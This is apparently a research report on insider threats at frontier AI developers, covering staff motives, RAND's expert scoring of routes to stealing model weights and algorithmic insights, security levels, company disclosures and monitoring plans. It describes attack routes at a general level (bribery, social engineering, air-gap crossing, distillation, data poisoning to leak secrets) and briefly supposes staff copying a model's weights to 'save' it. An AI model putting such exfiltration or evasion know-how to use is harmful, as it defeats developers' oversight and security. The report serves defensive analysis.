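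Grievance over pay is a different motive because a raise for someone else can cause it. In August 2025, while Meta was hiring, OpenAI gave special awards to about a third of its staff, mostly researchers and engineers, according to The Verge. Those employees then had more to lose, but the awards also gave the rest of the staff a possible reason to complain. In the CERT cases, a refused raise was a typical disappointment among people who later took files to a new job. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a refused grant of shares, and the employee could be angry over a sum that was trivial compared with what they already owned.

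Wealth may also lead people to resign. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that sudden riches could distract staff from the company's mission. Because thieves often take material shortly before they leave, a wave of departures would give Anthropic more accounts to review. Such a wave would be most likely in early 2027, after the 2026 results allow staff to sell the additional 35%.

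### Bets and share trades

An insider can also make money without giving a secret to anyone. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so an employee who knows when a product will launch can bet on the date.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, under the name "AlphaRaccoon", by betting on which people would top Google's list of search trends for 2025 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when internal data showed D4vd ahead (Fortune, 2026). At one point the market had given D4vd almost no chance. The charges carry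 a maximum of 50 years in prison (Fortune, 2026, separate article), but maximum sentences are a poor guide to what judges impose. Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count and received less than one year in total.

Spagnuolo had worked at Google since 2014 and allegedly bet $2.7 million, according to The Next Web's *A Google engineer used internal search data to bet $2.7m on Polymarket* (2026). The amount suggests he did not need money, although he could have started with much less and bet his winnings again. If the allegations are true, a well-paid employee risked a long career for a gain of less than half the amount he bet.

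OpenAI dismissed an employee over similar conduct. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the company found that the person had used its confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Without knowing the employee's pay or winnings, we can't tell whether they were short of money, though Gizmodo joked in the subheading of *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* that the paycheck apparently wasn't enough.

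Insider trading on prediction markets may be more common than one dismissal suggests. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 digital wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The firm looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets. The figure does not show that 60 employees were trading, because one person can own several wallets and some of the owners could be lucky gamblers, or suppliers and journalists who had heard something.

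Such bets can leak information to rivals, though they cannot transfer weights or an algorithm. If an insider stakes enough on a model being released before Friday, the odds rise, and competitors can see them. The anonymity also removes one of the main difficulties for an insider acting on their own initiative, which is finding a buyer who will not report them.

Employees can also profit by trading shares on inside information. Anthropic's staff may know about a new model or a serious fault before other investors do, and US law forbids them to trade on such information when it is important. The ban can also cover trades in another company's shares. In 2024 a civil jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading for buying options in a similar company after learning that Medivation was about to be bought. An AI developer's employee could face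 the same claim for betting against a software firm just before the developer released a competing tool.

### People without equity

Few of these figures apply to the contractors, data workers and support agents who work for AI developers. A few of them own shares, since Anthropic's lock-up covers some consultants, but most contract staff work for a supplier and are paid by the hour. In 2023 Time reported that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

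In the bribery model, a support agent who would lose $7,200 could profit from any bribe above $2,160. The alleged bribe in the Coinbase case was $200 a photograph, so eleven photographs would be enough. An agent who expected to find another job within a month would have $600 to lose and could profit from a single photograph.

Contract staff rarely have direct access to weights, but they may see users' conversations, unreleased models or the instructions researchers use to judge a model's answers. Giving all of them enough equity to outweigh a bribe would be expensive, but a developer could pay them to report bribe offers. A $5,000 reward for a credible report would be worth more to the support agent than a $2,160 bribe and would carry no risk of prison, though the company would have to check for agents who invented an offer to collect the reward.

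## Expert threat models: insiders or outside attackers as the route to weights and secrets

An intelligence service or criminal gang that wants an AI developer's weights or secrets can hack in from outside, use an insider, or do both. Known cases are a poor guide to which route is more likely to succeed, because no theft of closely held frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. The main alternative source of evidence is the judgement of security specialists, which RAND collected in two studies, one on model weights and one on algorithmic insights.

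### RAND's study of model weights

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers used interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts vouched for real uses that were still secret.

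They then defined five operational capacities, which rank attacks by the people, time and money behind them.

| Operational capacity | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million |
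| 4. Standard state operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

A disgruntled employee acting alone belongs in the third group. Such a person has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access, and RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each capacity. Scores run from 1, meaning a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The table gives RAND's scores for recruiting or placing insiders, and then for several ways of breaking in remotely.

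| Attack vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown flaw (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
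| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All three technical methods at the bottom score at least as high as bribery for every kind of attacker. The gap is widest for weak attackers, who can download a hacking tool but could not easily approach an employee. For top-priority state operations, every method scores 5, so the scale cannot show which one a major power would find easiest.

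RAND gives deceiving staff the highest scores of any method. It lists this as a way to steal credentials, separately from human intelligence, but an employee who is deceived is an unwitting insider. The study therefore rates deceiving honest staff as an easier way in than using corrupt staff.

The bribery scores assume that the target is an average technology company with basic security, so they may not fit an AI developer. In the earlier bribery model, a researcher with $10 million of unvested equity wanted more than $3 million, three times the budget of a third-level operation. A standard state operation could afford that researcher, but not a researcher with the average equity holding at Anthropic, who wanted $13.2 million. The scores may also understate how easily attackers can bribe low-paid staff. The Brazilian IT worker who allegedly sold his login reportedly received less than $3,000,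 which even a second-level attacker could pay.

### Security levels and insiders

RAND also describes five security levels, each meant to stop attackers of the matching capacity. Level 2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, strong authentication and keeping weights off laptops. It is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

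Level 3 is the first to cover insiders. The developer authorises fewer people to access the weights and has them work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. At level 4 the developer adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors. Level 5 requires supervised access for everyone and, except in production, a completely isolated network. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024.

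A limit on outgoing data works against both hackers and insiders. At one megabyte a second, stealing two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But the limit also has to leave room for the many legitimate answers a popular model sends out. Some of RAND's experts thought developers could impose such limits with little inconvenience, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and badly disrupt normal use.

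The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered that limit unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces would make the number matter less, because researchers could run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

### Why the ranking changes for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights in July 2026. They list 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. Six are new: recruiting or exploiting former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information.

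Most of these would be useless for copying weights, mainly because weights are too large. A 500-word page takes up about three kilobytes, and a person can read it aloud in under four minutes. Two terabytes equals more than 600 million such pages, which would take over 4,000 years to read aloud. But a one-page insight can leak through a telephone call or a glimpse of a whiteboard. Experts at the RAND workshop said the attention mechanism, the idea at the centre of most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard call or a chat at a party.

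Elicitation means drawing out secrets in conversation. An intelligence officer at a conference might describe a training problem, suggest a wrong solution and wait for a helpful researcher to correct it. The researcher may never learn who the officer was. AI researchers are good targets because their profession rewards open discussion, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

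The workshop participants ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to insights. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including former employees, exposed credentials and social engineering. These routes depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

| Type of insider | Importance for weights | Importance for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Employee deceived into giving up a login | High | High, since chats and documents contain insights |
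| Employee who talks too freely | Low, except for revealing how security works | High |
| Former employee | Low without files or a working login | High, even for weak attackers |
| Employee who takes a bribe | High if they can reach the weights | High across much of the technical staff |
| Placed agent | High only after gaining access | High sooner, but limited by what colleagues share |

The ratings are a judgement based on both studies, not scores from either. Insiders matter more as a route to insights than to weights, mainly because far more staff know the insights than can access the weights.

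Outside hackers still matter because one who gets into a developer's messaging system could read thousands of technical discussions, far more than a single employee is likely to hear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat ordinary attacks on laptops and communications as primary threats, alongside human intelligence. Competitors can also infer some insights from a released product, without a hacker or an insider. Once one company had shown that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length, others knew that the approach worked.

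Companies' own AI tools can also widen an insider's access. If a coding assistant can search every project, an employee may be able to get a secret from it that the company's permissions would otherwise keep from them, perhaps without asking for it.

The study describes five insight security levels, matched to the same five kinds of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that nobody knows more than their work requires. Level 2 uses informal need-to-know sharing, and level 3 makes this formal and adds monitoring for unusual behaviour. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so an agent placed inside the developer should reach only one area of research. Level 5 forbids anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments and may require staff to live on site.

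Such isolation also prevents researchers from combining ideas, which is much of their job. The experts disagreed more about whether the secrets justified strong measures than about whether the measures would work.

### Anthropic's basic and sophisticated insiders

In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic classified insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights. A basic insider had no such access, while a sophisticated insider had permanent access or could request it temporarily. The names are misleading because they don't reflect skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department would count as a basic insider.

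The distinction determined whom Anthropic promised to stop under its ASL-3 Security Standard, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, who are the people best placed to copy the weights, and all state-compromised insiders, including basic ones. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4.

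Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended this narrow scope by saying he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists at that level of capability. On that view, stopping most opportunistic attackers contains most of the danger. This is reasonable for theft by a state, which may already have weapons experts, but less convincing for an insider who publishes the weights, since terrorists could then download them.

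A separate dispute concerns Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers run Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. He argued that one of the cloud companies, with a senior executive's approval, could give its own team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

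Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of the company's cloud environments. Karnofsky said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, and cited CISA's definition of an insider, which includes vendors. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He thought the broader reading would increase the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

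Karnofsky rejected that estimate. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic. He could not explain why the policy instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights". He later said he thought the policy did cover cloud staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic was well protected against them.

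Under the definitions used here, a cloud technician with authorised access to the servers is an insider, so Karnofsky's broad use of the word is sound. An executive who orders a theft is less clearly an insider, because authority over a data centre does not include permission to read a customer's data. But Habryka has the stronger argument about what the policy promised, because few readers would expect a promise to resist corporate espionage to exclude executives at the companies that hold the weights.

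The dispute did not settle the technical question of whether those executives could succeed. Amazon says its servers give its own operators no way to read customers' data, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design. Habryka answered that possessing the hardware makes many other attacks possible. He thought a moderately skilled team with unrestricted access to a typical server could obtain the weights.

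### How current frameworks treat insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has much broader aims, covering misuse inside the company as well as theft. Once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that developers prevent even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, from using models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4. Both recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

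Anthropic's plan relies heavily on monitoring. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Such a search might have caught Ding, whose uploads were in Google's logs long before anyone looked, but it would do little to stop someone from sharing secrets in conversation outside the office. The roadmap also expresses doubts about whether isolated networks, a central part of RAND's level 5, are feasible within one or two years.

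Google DeepMind based the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework on RAND's levels. The framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so a model could help with a biological attack without the framework recommending protection against the developer's own staff.

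The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on general controls, such as limiting each employee's access to what their job requires. These controls reduce the harm that both insiders and hackers can do, but readers outside the company cannot easily tell from them which insiders OpenAI expects to stop.

### Whether attackers will turn to people

Attackers tend to choose the easiest route, so better technical defences should push them towards recruiting staff. Suppose hacking a developer has a 60% chance of success and recruiting an insider has a 30% chance. A sensible attacker would hack. If the developer then cut the chance of a successful hack to 10%, the attacker would recruit an insider instead. The chance of theft would halve, but insiders would account for all of it. A growing share of insider cases could therefore reflect better technical defences rather than less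 honest staff.

Attackers can also switch from recruiting an insider to trying to break in from outside. When Joe Tidy stalled over the Medusa recruiter's offer, the group tried to break into his account with repeated login requests.

AI is likely to make hacking cheaper by helping attackers find software flaws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues price individual zero-days (previously unknown flaws) at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would use up a second-level attacker's entire budget. In the August 2025 final of a US Defense Department contest, automated systems found 18 zero-days in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI models have improved greatly since then. If flaws become cheap enough, small groups could carry out attacks that RAND's experts thought feasible mainly for crime syndicates and states.

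Defenders can use the same tools, and if a company fixes a flaw before attackers exploit it, none of them can use it. Who has the advantage depends on whether companies can fix flaws as fast as attackers can find and use them. If they can, people will increasingly be the remaining weakness. AI could also make people easier to deceive, for instance by imitating a manager's voice.

Outside attackers can also try to copy a model through its public interface by working out the weights from its answers, a method called model extraction. RAND notes that researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, but its experts differed widely on the prospects for a full theft. Their average score was only 1 for crime syndicates and 3 for top-priority state operations.

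Distillation is easier because the attacker doesn't need the original weights. The attacker collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. RAND's experts gave distillation a 2 for both crime syndicates and standard state operations. That score now looks too low. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is correct, a company can readily carry out distillation on a large scale.

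A distilled model only imitates the original, and training it takes computing power that a thief with the original weights would not need. But an imitation may satisfy a competitor that wants similar performance on programming tasks. Distillation therefore reduces the incentive to recruit an insider much more for some attackers, particularly commercial ones, than for a state that wants the exact model to study or run without safeguards.

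Remote intrusion and deceived employees seem to be the more likely routes to the weights of a developer with ordinary security. Recruiting someone with access would become more attractive against a developer at RAND's level 3 or 4. People are already the easiest route to insights, and stronger technical defences would make the other routes even harder.

### Attacks that combine insiders and outsiders

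Many serious attacks would combine both categories, with an insider helping an outsider get in. The insider might provide a login, connect a device, change a security setting or tell hackers which server to look for. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. An employee could plug it in without any hacking skill, and the hackers would not have to enter the building.

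To see why the combination is effective, suppose an attacker must get into the network, reach the server that holds the weights, and move the files out unnoticed.

| Attacker (illustrative) | Enter network | Reach server | Move files out | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers alone | 40% | 20% | 25% | 2% |
| Ordinary employee alone | 100% | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Hackers with that employee's help | 100% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
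| Hackers with an administrator's help | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The ordinary employee poses almost no threat alone but makes the hackers two and a half times as likely to succeed. Anthropic would call this employee a basic insider, so a company that worried only about people with access to the weights would overlook the risk. The administrator is far more valuable to the hackers but is harder to recruit and more closely watched.

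The Tesla plot called for an employee to install malware while hackers distracted the security team. Xu's recruit at Safran, who did not have access to the designs himself, likewise infected a colleague's laptop.

Insiders may also help attackers without knowing it. RAND traces a breach at the password company LastPass partly to an employee's home computer, where an available update to a media program had gone uninstalled for more than two years. RAND also describes how hackers might break an important service in the hope that staff, under pressure to repair it, will connect an isolated system to the outside.

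Isolated (air-gapped) networks depend especially on people because data has to enter and leave on physical devices. RAND cites a report by the security firm ESET that found 17 families of malware designed to cross air gaps on USB devices over 15 years. Stronger isolation therefore blocks many purely remote attacks but makes anyone allowed to carry a drive in or out more valuable to attackers.

If hackers use a login that an employee sold them, investigators relying only on the logs may conclude that it was stolen, so published counts could leave out the insider's role in some attacks.

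### How much the experts' judgement is worth

Expert judgement has a clear advantage over court files and surveys because some experts know about secret cases, which an estimate based only on published incidents would miss. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

But RAND's experts varied widely in their views on human intelligence, though they broadly agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed less about states than about weak attackers. This makes their judgments least reliable on the matters most relevant here. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are the researchers' summary of these comments, not a mathematical average. With only two insider-threat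 specialists among the 32 experts, a one-point difference between bribery and a zero-day attack deserves little weight.

The insights study was smaller, with twenty experts, ten in person at a workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely. Three had expertise in human intelligence attacks. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated each attack on a binary scale, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If 16 of 20 experts say an attack is feasible, that measures how widely they agree, not whether it has an 80% chance of success, so the scores in the two studies are not directly comparable.

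The experts' backgrounds also affected their answers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most from the intelligence community considered it essential for defending against states. A workshop with more former spies might have ranked human intelligence even higher. The two studies share a framework and some authors, so their agreement that insiders are a serious risk is not fully independent.

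RAND estimated the chance that a single attempt would succeed, not how many attempts a developer should expect. The less feasible route could therefore succeed more often overall. Suppose that bribery succeeds in 70% of attempts and hacking in 30%, but attackers try bribery once and hacking 20 times. On average, they would succeed about six times by hacking and less than once by bribery.

Actual thefts would be the best test of these judgements, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case, and as of early December 2026 none appears to have become public since.

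## What insiders at AI developers can reach: company disclosures and staff accounts

RAND's experts based their bribery scores on an average technology company, but the harm an insider could do at a particular AI developer depends on what its staff can open, copy or overhear. Developers publish little about this. Most public information comes from former employees and unnamed sources, who may hold grievances, and from companies that want to reassure customers and investors.

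### OpenAI's shared code and research notes

The fullest account is AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open the code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

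A monorepo lets an engineer who changes a shared component find and test every program that depends on it without asking other teams for access. Google has stored most of its code this way for many years, so using a monorepo isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. Such broad access matters more at an AI developer because training code records algorithmic insights, including settings that the company may have found only through expensive experiments.

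Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, described much the same arrangement in a blog post. He wrote that the company had a giant monorepo and ran almost entirely on Slack, though it had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. He said he did not leave because of any personal drama, and he was not writing about security, so he had little reason to exaggerate employees' access.

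OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. These statements are consistent with what the former staff described. The reply is fairly reassuring about weights but less so about insights, because OpenAI said only that "much of" its most sensitive work is kept separately.

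An earlier breach is consistent with both accounts. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's AI designs from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Reuters' sources said staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has made a similar complaint under his own name. He says he sent the board a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign theft of weights and algorithmic secrets. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising these concerns. Aschenbrenner has an obvious grievance, but he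 says he wrote the memo before he was dismissed.

The sources' description of the repository deserves more trust than their opinion of management's priorities, because OpenAI confirmed part of the description and outsiders can't check the opinion. Their accounts may also be out of date. One source said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. That was about a month before staff found the recorder that Alfozan allegedly planted, so that case cannot have prompted the move. OpenAI would be unlikely to reassign so many engineers to fix a small problem. On 2 November it announced a "security sprint" with researchers from an outside organisation, Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

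Less is known about access inside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path to some of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, that stayed open for several weeks before anyone noticed the problem. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

### How AI assistants make broad access more useful

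Reuters notes that OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be attackers. AI agents can now sift through it for them. Suppose a repository has five million lines of code and an engineer can skim 1,000 an hour. Reading it all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Language models process text in fragments called tokens. At ten tokens a line, the code comes to 50 million tokens, which a model could read for $50 at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

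An assistant also helps a spy who doesn't know what to look for. A keyword search for a secret project works only if the user knows its code name, but the user can ask an assistant which recent experiments made training more stable, then ask it to explain the results. This matters most for recruited employees outside research, who may have broad access but lack the expertise to recognise a valuable insight.

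Assistants can also combine facts that are harmless separately. A calendar, a travel plan and a staff list might together reveal who will discuss a subject, where and when. According to a court filing described by Reuters, Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Without the tool, he would probably have had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why an engineer wanted to know.

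The same tools can help the company's investigators, because a plain-language question shows what somebody wanted much more clearly than a list of opened files does. But the company has to read the questions in time. No public evidence indicates that anyone found Alfozan's searches suspicious before staff found the recorder.

A developer can respond by giving the assistant narrower permissions than the employee has. An engineer might still be able to open any file in the monorepo, but the assistant would search only the projects the engineer works on. That would bring back some of the old difficulty of finding things, but it would also make the assistant less useful to honest staff.

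### Restricted areas, vetting and former intelligence officers

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on how large technology companies were responding to espionage. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises its findings:

| Company | Restricted areas | People and vetting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Turnstiles, "tented spaces", and separate areas for public and private meeting rooms | Hires from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as head of corporate security |
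| Anthropic | None described | Former intelligence staff in "internal risk" roles that watch employees, strict vetting, access controls and monitoring |
| Meta | A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter | Senior vice-presidents need approval to visit |

"Tented" probably comes from OpenAI's practice of putting the people cleared for a secret project in a "tent". The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff working on the model later released as o1 had to check that a colleague was in the right tent before discussing it in a shared space.

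OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Such people may be more useful for dealing with governments than for identifying disgruntled employees. Anthropic has also advertised a more practical job, according to The American Prospect, for an intelligence specialist whose duties would include tracking how states target the AI sector. The salary was between $180,000 and $230,000.

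The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Its claims about turnstiles and closed buildings are probably accurate, because hundreds of employees could contradict them, but they don't show how well the measures work. A closed building makes it harder to overhear researchers or photograph a whiteboard, but it doesn't stop someone inside from copying weights over the network. Somebody hid a recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room even though the company had rules about who could enter it.

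In December the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Level 3 is the first that RAND designed to stop insiders, so a company just below it may be well defended against ordinary hackers but not against its own staff.

### Pressure on staff in Anthropic's prospectus

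Anthropic's prospectus also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. That could produce coerced insiders as well as recruited ones. The prospectus describes this pressure only as a possibility, whereas it describes false applicants as something that has already happened.

The State of AI, a news site, points out that a company is legally liable for such statements, so they deserve more weight than its marketing. But companies also list very many risks because they fear lawsuits over omissions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called most such documents repetitious boilerplate. Anthropic first filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, 17 days after the FBI arrested Alfozan,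 when any lawyer would have thought of the subject. The warning is therefore poor evidence that anyone has pressured Anthropic's staff.

### Openness, compartments and speed

Supporters of openness inside a company argue mainly that it speeds up research. French-Owen praised OpenAI for letting people start work on a promising idea without waiting for permission. Openness can also attract staff. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, although he expected the company to become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI.

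Some staff have also argued for openness as a way to hold developers to account. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to support a culture of open criticism. They argued that employees were among the few people who could provide this oversight, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. Compartmentalizing work can still weaken oversight by staff, because employees can't object to a dangerous project they don't know about.

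Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 letter defending the public release of model weights that foreign adversaries are good at espionage and could steal models from most technology companies fairly easily. He concluded that closed models would keep the technology from small companies and universities but not from those adversaries. His argument depends on theft being easy, so better security weakens it. It also applies less to algorithmic insights, which Meta doesn't necessarily publish with the weights.

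Supporters of compartmentalization, which limits what each employee knows, stress that a small leak could be very valuable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. He had said in 2023 that Anthropic limited how many of its staff knew about its most valuable improvements in training. If each researcher knows only some of them, a spy has to recruit several people to learn them all. After Alfozan's arrest, researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

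Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition means AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, lends this some support. Two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date. The New York Times saw the messages, so this account doesn't depend on anyone's memory. However, the warning was about the models' behaviour and security, not spying by staff.

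Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival, and a theft of its best insights would wipe out the whole lead. If strict compartments slowed its research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, they would help preserve the lead only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If they slowed research by only 2%, a cut of more than four points would be enough. A developer concerned mainly with its lead should therefore put a few of its most valuable insights in compartments and leave most ordinary work open.

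The example leaves out harm to the public, which could justify stricter measures than a company would choose for itself. It also assumes that the rival doesn't slow down. If a government made all the leading American developers adopt the same controls, none would lose ground to the others, though they might still lose some to developers abroad.

### Belief, alarm, loyalty and attachment

Some staff at AI developers have strong beliefs about AI, which may give them motives that would be rare at an ordinary software company.

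| Motive | Known disclosures | Still only a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in open release | Leaks by outside recipients that may fit | An employee publishing a developer's closely held weights |
| Alarm about safety | Public warnings, and a disputed leak of a planning document | Sabotage of a model to stop its development |
| National loyalty | None established in court at an AI developer | Passing weights or insights to a home country out of loyalty |
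| Attachment to a model | Blake Lemoine's release of conversations at Google | Copying a model's weights to save it |

**Belief in open release.** No public evidence shows that the people who leaked Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's older model thought everyone should have them, though they may have. In 2023 an anonymous person posted an internal Google memo on Discord, which argued that openly available models were catching up with Google's own. The memo's subject suggests that the leaker believed in openness, but they might equally have wanted to embarrass Google. Employees with this belief can act on it lawfully by moving to a developer that publishes its weights.

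Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic risks from AI exists even "within our organization", Nolan reports. Few companies have employees who think the company's main product might destroy humanity. So far such staff have mostly resigned or spoken out, and neither action is an insider threat. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in 2026, warning that developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

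Aschenbrenner's dismissal is harder to classify. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He says he removed anything sensitive from a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, then sent it to three outside researchers for comments. If so, he believed he was doing normal safety research, and the dispute was over whether the document was confidential.

Someone who fears AI has a strong reason not to publish a model's weights, because anyone could then use the model without safeguards. Sabotage would fit the motive better, since an employee could slow a project down by corrupting a training run or deleting results. No such case at an AI developer is publicly known, but a developer might find it hard to tell a small act of sabotage from a failed experiment.

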